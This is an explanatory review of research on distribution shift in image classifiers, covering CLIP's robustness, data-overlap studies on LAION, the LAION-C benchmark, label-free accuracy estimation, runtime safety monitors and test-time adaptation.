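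The ranking depends on how the model responds to each image, so knowing only that a model has trouble with teapots would be much less useful than knowing how it responds to a particular teapot. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the risk score of another image from the same class, the chance that a failing image ranked above a surviving one fell from about 85% to 55% for screens and from 80% to 58% for prints.

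"Mild" covers camera and lighting settings under which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy. That includes 44 of the 54 screen settings but only 51 of the 162 print settings. Under the 86 most extreme print settings, the method had a 51% chance of ranking a failing image above a surviving one, barely better than chance, although a ranking is also less useful there because most images fail. Wei and colleagues first explored the ranking on the same images they used to evaluate it. The gain remained when they swapped the two halves of the data, but nobody has tested it on a new set of images or checked whether the objects in the re-photographed pictures are still recognisable.

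Wei and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy of whole models. They fitted a regression on nine groups of related models and used it to predict the tenth, repeating this for each group. Under mild conditions, predictions based only on accuracy on clean images were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding each model's overall results under digital corruption, such as its accuracy and average confidence, reduced these errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

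So artificial tests can provide some information about whole models too. This does not contradict the low correlations of 2020, because the regression predicted accuracy rather than effective robustness. The re-photographed pictures also show the same scenes as the originals, and their changes in brightness and noise are far more like the digital changes than the differences found in a new collection of photographs.

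The image-by-image record was much less useful here than for choosing photographs. Wei and colleagues added summaries of it, such as how often a model's answer changed between an original and its damaged copy, to a fuller set of overall results. The average error fell from 3.4 to 2.3 points for prints but rose from 2.9 to 3.0 for screens.

A digital test can identify the images most likely to fail in print and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs are fragile for both models, perhaps because the object is small or half hidden, and that both models give these 20 the lowest probabilities under digital corruption. Model A misclassifies 10 of them when they are digitally corrupted, and model B misclassifies 15. On the printed versions, A misclassifies 16 and B misclassifies 12, again all from the same 20. Testing the riskiest 20% in print would therefore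 find every failure of both models, but the digital test would rank A above B even though B makes fewer errors on the prints.

To rank images, it is enough that images fragile in one condition are also fragile in another. Ranking models is harder because it requires knowing how much performance each model loses in the new condition, and that loss can depend on factors the digital test doesn't measure. A harbour operator could therefore use simulated fog to decide which scenes to photograph first on a foggy day, but should choose between two models by running both on the photographs.

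## Have models trained on web-scale data solved the problem?

In the 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more varied data was the only kind of intervention that helped on several natural shifts. The gains were small, at most about 2 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 among the accurate models. One network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would have lost 8.6.

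Taori and colleagues found that training on more images of the same kind changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, some with as little as 1/32 of the data and others with as few as 125 of the 1,000 classes. Because these training sets were all smaller than ImageNet, the experiment could not have detected a benefit that begins only at hundreds of millions of images.

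### What made CLIP more robust

The first large gains came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

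*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. Part of this difference may arise because the loss is measured from accuracy on ImageNet, which is itself a mild shift for a model trained on web pictures. But CLIP also did much better than earlier models on several other shifts.

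CLIP differed from those models in the number of images, their source, the use of language in training and in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed one set of images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these images, the text included the name of the class. They then trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. On most of the natural shifts, both followed roughly the same line, so learning from captions added no robustness. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

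Fang and colleagues also tried to get CLIP's robustness without a language model. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models by the usual measure. They started with a network trained on the images alone to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. CLIP, trained on all the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

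The wording of the phrases made no real difference either. In more than a hundred experiments, some wordings seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Other models trained on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. To judge the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet.

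The remaining explanation is the source of the images, since the evidence against language as a direct cause is strong. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without paying anyone to label them. But crediting the training distribution could mean either that varied images teach a network features that work in unfamiliar conditions, or that the web already contains the conditions in the tests.

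### Did the training data already contain the test conditions?

Either explanation is good news for a company that sorts drawings, but the difference matters for a rescue drone. If variety teaches general features, the drone may cope with a kind of smoke that nobody has photographed. If the model instead needs examples of each condition, good benchmark scores are no reason to expect it to.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for copies of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They compared images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings. LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised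 35% of the drawings without a close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

This correlation doesn't prove that the duplicates caused the higher accuracy, because a simple drawing of a common object is both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match. The researchers therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the closest image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was even closer to the test image. Doing this for all six test sets removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the total.

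| Test set | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.1% |

Accuracy on drawings and other renditions fell by 5 to 6 points, but most of CLIP's advantage remained. When the researchers removed only the training images close to ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP still recognised 44.8% of the sketches. They estimated that a model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would recognise about 14%.

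They acknowledged an important limit of the deletion. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left many sketches of other animals in the training set. CLIP could have learned what sketches look like from those.

The next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the image kept its fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of accepted images were of the right kind. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions. Even in the collection left over from the 2023 experiment, at least 6.4% were renditions.

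They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, with and without renditions, and also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training images | Average accuracy on natural images | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

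Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional drop was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. They did help a little, since a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without similar sketches of dogs in its training data, but it does much worse when that data contains no sketches. The high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore poor evidence that web-scale models can handle a style they were not trained on.

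The evidence from ordinary photographs is more encouraging. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION images. The 2023 study also found that LAION was no closer to these three test sets than ImageNet was. So neither near copies nor renditions explain the gains there, and models may well learn something more general from varied photographs. But neither study ran the equivalent test for ObjectNet, which would be to remove, for example, all photographs of objects from unusual angles. CLIP's embeddings may also capture what is in an image better than the camera angle, so the similarity measure could miss this kind of overlap.

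Mayilvahanan and colleagues plausibly expect their result to hold for other kinds of shift and for larger datasets, but they tested only one kind of shift. Fog would be a useful second case. The web contains many pictures of foggy streets, so a model that handles fog well may do so because it trained on them. Retraining it without any foggy pictures would show how well it handles weather missing from its training data.

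### LAION-C

Researchers can also keep the training data unchanged and design test conditions that are unlikely to occur in it. The noise, blur and compression in ImageNet-C are common on the web, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead uses six artificial distortions, each at five levels of intensity.

The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of one large network before and after extra training on images with these distortions.

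| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical segments in its original colours | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares of a grid in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
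| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The original pictures come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16, such as bird, boat, chair and "car & truck", so that people could take the test without learning a thousand class names. Each class has 273 pictures, and there are 131,040 distorted images in all. At the highest intensity, either people or a standard network performed at chance.

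Li and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. Models also scored lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a distortion that destroys most of the picture is hard even when it is familiar. The extra training raised average accuracy from 57% to 88%, which shows that enough information usually survives to classify the image.

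They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between sets of images, here using embeddings from a CLIP model:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

For each set, μ is the average embedding and Σ describes how the embeddings vary around it. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that LAION-C images look unlike typical web pictures, but it can't prove that the web lacks such pictures, because a few thousand mosaics among 400 million images would hardly change μ or Σ.

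Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 students. The models included large networks trained on web data and small ones trained only on ImageNet. The students completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory, with a bonus for good scores. In each trial, they looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

On the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, the best models roughly matched the best people, although people beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better than the best person. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed networks on distorted images.

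The comparison somewhat favors the models because it takes the best of 58 in each condition, while a company has to choose one model for all conditions. Most models still did worse than people on the mosaic and glitched images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general multimodal models from 2024, also had difficulty with the benchmark, though newer models have since replaced both.

The models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

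κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If both are right 80% of the time, e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 80% of images, κ is 0.375. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to about 0.4. This could help a person who checks a model's answers, because in the example both are wrong on only 10% of the images rather than 20%. It also makes it harder for that person to predict which images the model will get wrong.

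Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, among other clues, but they did not test this. A model could use the surrounding water to recognise a boat under a layer of stickers. That would raise its score on LAION-C but would not help it recognise a boat on a trailer.

### Do the distortions predict performance in fog or a new hospital?

LAION-C makes it less likely that web-scale models have improved only because their training data contain the test conditions. Li and colleagues showed that the scores of nine web-scale models varied more on LAION-C than on other benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with about 10. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that LAION-C scores predict accuracy in fog, where a different model may do best.

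The earlier experiments with artificial changes suggest that robustness to an artificial change carries over to a natural one when both affect the same cues. Stickers and geometric shapes hide parts of an object, as mud on a lens or a parked van would, so some robustness could plausibly carry over to those cases. None of the six distortions reduces contrast with distance, as fog does.

Moving a model to a new hospital causes a shift that resembles LAION-C's distortions even less. A different scanner or stain changes the whole image slightly, and the diagnosis may depend on fine texture. The large network in the table classified 99.8% of the undistorted LAION-C pictures correctly because categories such as boats and birds are easy to tell apart. Distinguishing tumour from healthy tissue is much harder, even without a shift.

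An operator may find the result of the extra training more useful than the ranking of models. If fog behaves like these distortions, training on footage from the foggy harbour would improve accuracy there far more than general robustness would. LAION-C is more relevant to conditions that nobody thought to film.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models support the view that captions are unnecessary. Meta's DINOv3 learned from images alone, while Google's SigLIP 2 learned from images with text. *DINOv3* (2025) reports scores for the two models within 2.3 points of each other on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. DINOv3 was clearly better on ImageNet-C, with a corruption error of 19.6 compared with 30.0 for SigLIP 2. It also improved on its predecessor, DINOv2, by 13 points on ObjectNet, 10 on ImageNet-R and 6 on ImageNet-Sketch. These figures don't show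 whether the scores reflect general robustness or better coverage of the test conditions, because nobody seems to have repeated the filtering experiments on DINOv3's training images.

A change in camera position is a distribution shift that matters for robots and vehicles. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models' features work when an object is seen from a new angle, and DINOv3 did best. The larger DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO when the models had several reference views, but better in the hardest test, where the reference views came from only one range of angles.

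A model designed for one kind of robustness can still lack other kinds. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a version of CLIP designed for robustness scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than CLIP itself. It also did worse than CLIP on RTA-100, a set of photographs in which a misleading word appears on or near the object. SigLIP 2 did better than both in nearly all the tests.

Routine image edits still affect some widely used models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine changes, including JPEG compression, brightness and simulated fog, to images for four CLIP and two DINOv2 networks. For each image, they calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all its edited versions. Every embedding has length 1, so the radius is 0 if the edits don't change the embedding and 1 if the embeddings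 are spread evenly in all directions. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8 give a radius of about 0.32.

The edits often moved the embeddings a long way, and glass blur reduced the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. CLIP networks with the newer transformer architecture were consistently more stable than ResNets of similar size. But a small radius alone doesn't make a model useful, because a network that gave every image the same embedding would have a radius of 0 and recognise nothing. So when Liu and colleagues trained networks to be more stable, they added a second objective that preserved the networks' usefulness for other tasks.

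Accuracy can fall much further on photographs from real cameras. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, including models trained on captions and models trained on images alone. Average accuracy was below 20% under the light and camera settings they class as extreme, though some of these photographs may be too dark or too bright for anyone to recognise what they show.

### Conditions that the web covers badly

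Web-scale datasets are large, but they mostly contain pictures that people chose to post, so they can still cover a particular region, machine or accident poorly.

Language filters make the geographical bias worse. According to Fang and colleagues, OpenAI's method kept only images with English captions, and YFCC-15M keeps only those with English titles or descriptions. Both rules exclude many photographs from places where people write in other languages. Taori and colleagues listed the representation of different populations as a gap in their tests, and mentioned a data set with more images from Africa, Asia and South America as one way to examine it. Regional differences in performance can be large, as on the satellite benchmark FMoW, where models trained in the usual way did worst in Africa. A web-scale model may still have such differences even if it scores well on ImageNetV2.

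Medical images are scarce on the public web because hospitals have to protect their patients' privacy. Gupta and Passerone (2025) note in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* that medical data sets naturally differ in their patients, imaging protocols and equipment. Even a billion everyday photographs contain almost no information about how scanners from different manufacturers differ. A model may still learn useful general features from such photographs, but a hospital would need to test whether they work on scans from its own machines.

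Spurious backgrounds are a different problem, because the web contains many examples of the misleading pattern, such as cows on grass. If 1% of cow photographs show a beach, a set of 1,000 contains 10 beach photographs and a set of a million contains 10,000. The larger set gives a network far more chances to learn to recognize cows on sand. But grass is, on average, an equally good clue in both sets, so training still encourages the network to rely on it. In the experiments with parts of ImageNet, adding more data with the same mix of images raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

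Changing the mix of training images may work better. In the 2024 experiment with renditions, replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. If this holds for other gaps, a developer could add cows on beaches, or streets in Lagos, without losing much accuracy elsewhere, but would first have to know which images were missing.

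### What fine-tuning can undo

Companies usually fine-tune a web-scale model before using it, training it further on a smaller set of labelled images from their own task. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues, which found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

Lower effective robustness doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy under shift, as the comparison of models A and B showed, so the fine-tuned model may still be the better choice. But fine-tuning could also reduce accuracy under shift, say from 65% to 60%, while raising ordinary accuracy from 70% to 85%. The usual test would then show an improvement even though the system had become less safe in fog. This could happen if the company's footage came from a few sunny roads and fine-tuning made the model rely on cues that work only there.

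The fine-tuned web-scale model still scored about 14 points lower on iWildCam, the wildlife benchmark, with images from new cameras than with images from familiar ones. Nobody could have found that gap in the original model's published scores, because they were measured before fine-tuning. A company therefore has to repeat its fog tests on the version it will install in the car.

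## Can a loss of accuracy be noticed and corrected without labels?

All the scores above compare a model's answers with correct labels. A car driving in fog has no labels for what its camera sees, and a hospital may have to wait months for a biopsy to confirm a diagnosis. Without labels, the operator has only the new images, the model's answers and the model's confidence in each answer. Researchers use these to estimate accuracy, to find individual answers that are unreliable, and to adjust the model while it runs.

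### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new images. This estimate is reliable only if the model is calibrated on those images, and under shift the model often is not. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that on natural shifts from ImageNet, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average. Calibrating the model on unshifted images beforehand reduced the difference to 6.0 points.

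They proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled ordinary images that it did not train on, and record its error rate and a confidence score for each image.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of images scoring below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled new images. The share scoring below t is the estimated error rate.

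The score can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy, Σ p log p, which is highest when the model assigns all the probability to one class.

Suppose a harbour camera's model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 ordinary images. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets the threshold so that exactly 100 of those images have a confidence below it, which in this example is 0.7. If 250 of the next 1,000 images score below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The estimate is correct if the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, so the 250 images need not be the ones that the model gets wrong.

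The table gives the average error of both estimates, in percentage points, for networks calibrated on ordinary images. In the last four rows, each class is a broad category with several subcategories. The new images there show either subcategories from the training data, under various shifts, or subcategories absent from the training data.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
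| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but an estimate that is typically wrong by 18 points is little help in deciding whether to switch off a system.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Accuracy on the line offers another method, because the line, once fitted, predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy. Fitting it normally takes labelled images from the new conditions, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to fit it without labels.

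"Agreement-on-the-Line" measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When networks' accuracies on the original and shifted data followed a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates of pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. In that case, an engineer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data.

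Suppose a company has three networks, A, B and C, and compares their answers on ordinary images and on unlabelled images of fog.

| Pair | Agreement, ordinary images | Probit | Agreement, fog | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 93.3% | 1.50 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| A and C | 88.5% | 1.20 | 77.6% | 0.76 |
| B and C | 84.1% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 0.60 |

The probit falls by 0.5 on ordinary images and by 0.4 in fog between the top and bottom rows, so the slope is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The intercept is 1.00 − 0.8 × 1.50 = −0.2, and the middle row lies on the same line. If network A classifies 90% of labelled ordinary images correctly, its probit is 1.28. The line then predicts a probit of 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.82 in fog, or an accuracy of about 79%.

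A refined version also uses each network's own agreement rates in the new conditions. For every pair of networks h and h′, it sets

½[Φ⁻¹(acc₂(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc₂(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(agr₂) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(acc₁(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc₁(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(agr₁)},

where a is the slope, agr is the pair's agreement rate, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for ordinary and shifted images. Only the accuracies on the left are unknown, and with three or more networks a computer can solve for them. In the example, every pair lies exactly on the line, so both versions give the same answer. If A disagreed with B and C in fog more than the line predicts, the refined version would lower A's estimate.

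Baek and colleagues compared the refined version with ATC. The errors are again in percentage points.

| Shift | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Simulated fog (CIFAR-10) | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 |

On the first three shifts, the methods differed by less than a point. Agreement did much better on the wildlife cameras and the new hospital, where accuracy does not follow a tight line. But on the wildlife cameras, plain average confidence was slightly better still, with an error of 4.46 points.

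The main advantage of agreement is that, unlike with ATC, an engineer can check without labels whether to trust the estimate. If the agreement line fits poorly, the engineer has reason to distrust it. The line's R² was at least 0.97 on the first three shifts but only 0.42 on the wildlife cameras and 0.23 at the new hospital.

The method requires several networks, although copies saved during a single training run can be used instead. On ImageNetV2, such copies gave estimates with an error of 3.61 points. The two lines match only for neural networks, not for older kinds of classifier. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the approach to CLIP and other large pretrained models, for which the results depend on how the models being compared differ from one another.

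### Why no estimator works for every shift

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a certain shadow. The shadow appears in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. In the development data, half the patients are sick, so 60% of scans show the shadow and the model is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, only 36% of scans show it.

Label shift could explain why 36% of scans show the shadow, if the disease looks the same but only 10% of patients have it. The model's accuracy would then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%. Covariate shift could also explain it. In that case, as in the development data, a patient with a shadow still has a 75% chance of having the disease, and a patient without one has an 87.5% chance of being healthy. Accuracy would then be 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

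The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, and so are the model's answers and confidence. Any estimator will therefore give the same accuracy for both, which must be wrong for at least one. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, the unlabelled images determine its accuracy only if they and the original data together determine P(y|x) in the new conditions.

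Every estimator therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. For a simple linear classifier, Garg and colleagues show that ATC is exact when only the link between a spurious feature and the label changes. If the most clear-cut examples also disappear, as could easily happen in fog, ATC overestimates accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume an unchanged P(y|x), and studies cases where the population and data quality change together. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased under shift. It adds evidence from a large general-purpose model, which helps only if the two models do not make the same mistakes.

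Rare classes are a particular problem in medicine. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrated confidence separately for each class and tested this on altered images of everyday objects and on photographs of skin lesions from seven outside collections. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error in estimating accuracy from 4.38 to 3.50 points. But when a test contained only the two rarest classes of everyday object, the average error over several estimators was 27.0 points, and separate calibration reduced it only to 21.7.

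Accuracy may also be the wrong quantity to estimate, because a clinic cares about sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model detects. Li and colleagues' estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.0 points on average even with separate calibration, so a clinic that relied on them could miss a serious loss.

A small labelled sample is often a better option. If a specialist grades 100 randomly chosen scans and the model is right on 80, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is below the average error of either estimator on Camelyon17. This method requires no assumption about the kind of shift, but the sample has to be random, because grading only the scans that staff already find suspicious would make the model look worse than it is.

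### From a batch to a single image

Accuracy estimates made over a batch of images can be slow to show a drop. If a camera's model is 95% accurate for 23 hours and 60% accurate in the last hour, when there is fog, its accuracy for the day is 93.5%. Estimates over shorter batches show the drop sooner but are noisier.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested ways to estimate a radar detector's performance without labels as conditions changed. Average confidence became less reliable as the mix of the detector's answers shifted. Comparing the answers with the class frequencies in the training data gave more stable estimates, with most errors below 10 points. An error of nearly 10 points could still hide a large change in a detector that is usually right.

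A good estimate of accuracy over a batch also does not help a car decide whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. That decision requires judging a single image, and engineers use several kinds of check to do this.

**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** A detector scores how unusual each image is, using, for example, the model's confidence or how far its internal signals are from those for training images. Engineers set a threshold using ordinary images, and the detector flags any image that scores beyond it. The threshold has to be strict because, at 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds.

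Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a detector should be judged by how many wrong predictions it catches rather than by how well it recognizes unfamiliar images, because many unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 foggy frames wrong and 18 of 900 clear ones. A perfect fog detector would flag all 100 foggy frames, which would catch 20 of the 38 errors but also reject 80 correct predictions.

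Gradual change is hard to detect this way if engineers keep updating the detector's baseline from recent footage. When fog thickens over several hours, the footage may never differ much from that of the previous ten minutes. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but if engineers built it from summer footage, the detector will raise an alarm every winter.

**The system can refuse to answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold.** Coverage is the share of images it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, as in this invented example.

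| Conditions | Threshold | Coverage | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | 100% | 10% |
| Clear | 0.7 | 85% | 4% |
| Clear | 0.9 | 60% | 1% |
| Fog | 0.9 | 30% | 10% |

In clear air, a confidence threshold of 0.9 cuts the error to a tenth, but the system refuses 40% of images. In fog it refuses 70%, and its remaining answers are as unreliable as its answers in clear air without a threshold. This happens if the model is often confidently wrong in fog, since the threshold removes only low-confidence errors.

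Combining several networks can produce better confidence estimates. Diet and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which an ensemble of five networks performed best under artificial shifts, but ensembles did not prevent the rise in confidence under severe shift described earlier. Monte Carlo dropout, an alternative that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. In Diet and colleagues' own tests on traffic images, switching off parts of the early layers worked better for rain, while switching off parts of the last layers worked better for fog. An engineer would therefore have to know which condition to expect in order to choose the layers.

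**Checking the sensor.** Software can also look for dead pixels, saturated areas or low contrast, or compare the camera with a second sensor. These checks do not use the model's confidence, so they can work even when the model is confidently wrong. They can still fail, as Tesla's degradation detection did, and they cannot detect a problem that leaves the image sharp. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of an overturned truck and of people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images.

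### Adapting the model while it runs

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled images a model receives in use to change the model or the way it reaches its answers. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods in one code base. Some methods change a few of the model's parameters, some keep a memory of earlier images, and others only combine the model's answers to several altered copies of the current image.

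The methods that change parameters mostly try to lower the entropy of the model's predictions,

H(p) = −Σ p log p,

where p lists the class probabilities. If a model gives "pedestrian" 60% and "post" 40%, the entropy is 0.67. Moving to 90% and 10% lowers it to 0.33. The update therefore makes the model more certain of the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is right.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a well-known example, makes many altered copies of an image, keeps those with the most confident predictions and averages their predictions. It then adjusts the text phrases that CLIP compares with the image to lower the entropy of that average. Finally, it classifies the image and resets the phrases.

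The table gives accuracy for the same CLIP network. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the corruptions come from ImageNet-C.

| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | The text phrases | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| TPS | A small shift to each class's text embedding | 63.0% | 27.4% |
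| DoTA | Stored statistics on each class | 62.5% | 25.8% |
| ZERO | Only how it combines the answers | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| DeYO | Layers that rescale the network's internal signals | 57.9% | 35.0% |

TPS and DoTA did best on natural shifts but brought little improvement on corruptions, while DeYO did the reverse. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur alter the statistics of the model's internal signals, and that DeYO can correct this change. An operator would have to know the type of shift to choose well among these methods.

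Part of the gain on natural shifts is a general gain in accuracy. TPS raised accuracy by 3.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 3.6 points on ImageNet, so the gap between the two grew slightly. Its largest gain, 10.6 points, was on ImageNet-A, where the images were selected for difficulty in a way that exaggerates improvements.

Taking 20 update steps instead of one raised TPT's accuracy in one test from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long. Using more altered copies of each image, with a single step, brought a similar gain of 3.8 points. TPT took 0.35 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel almost 10 metres.

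### How adaptation makes a model worse

TPT normally resets after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, its accuracy dropped below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%. Early mistakes changed the phrases, which led to more mistakes, and each update increased the model's confidence in them. Other methods failed even in their standard form. R-TPT, designed to resist adversarial attacks, scored 4.5% on corrupted images, compared with 25.5% for the unadapted model.

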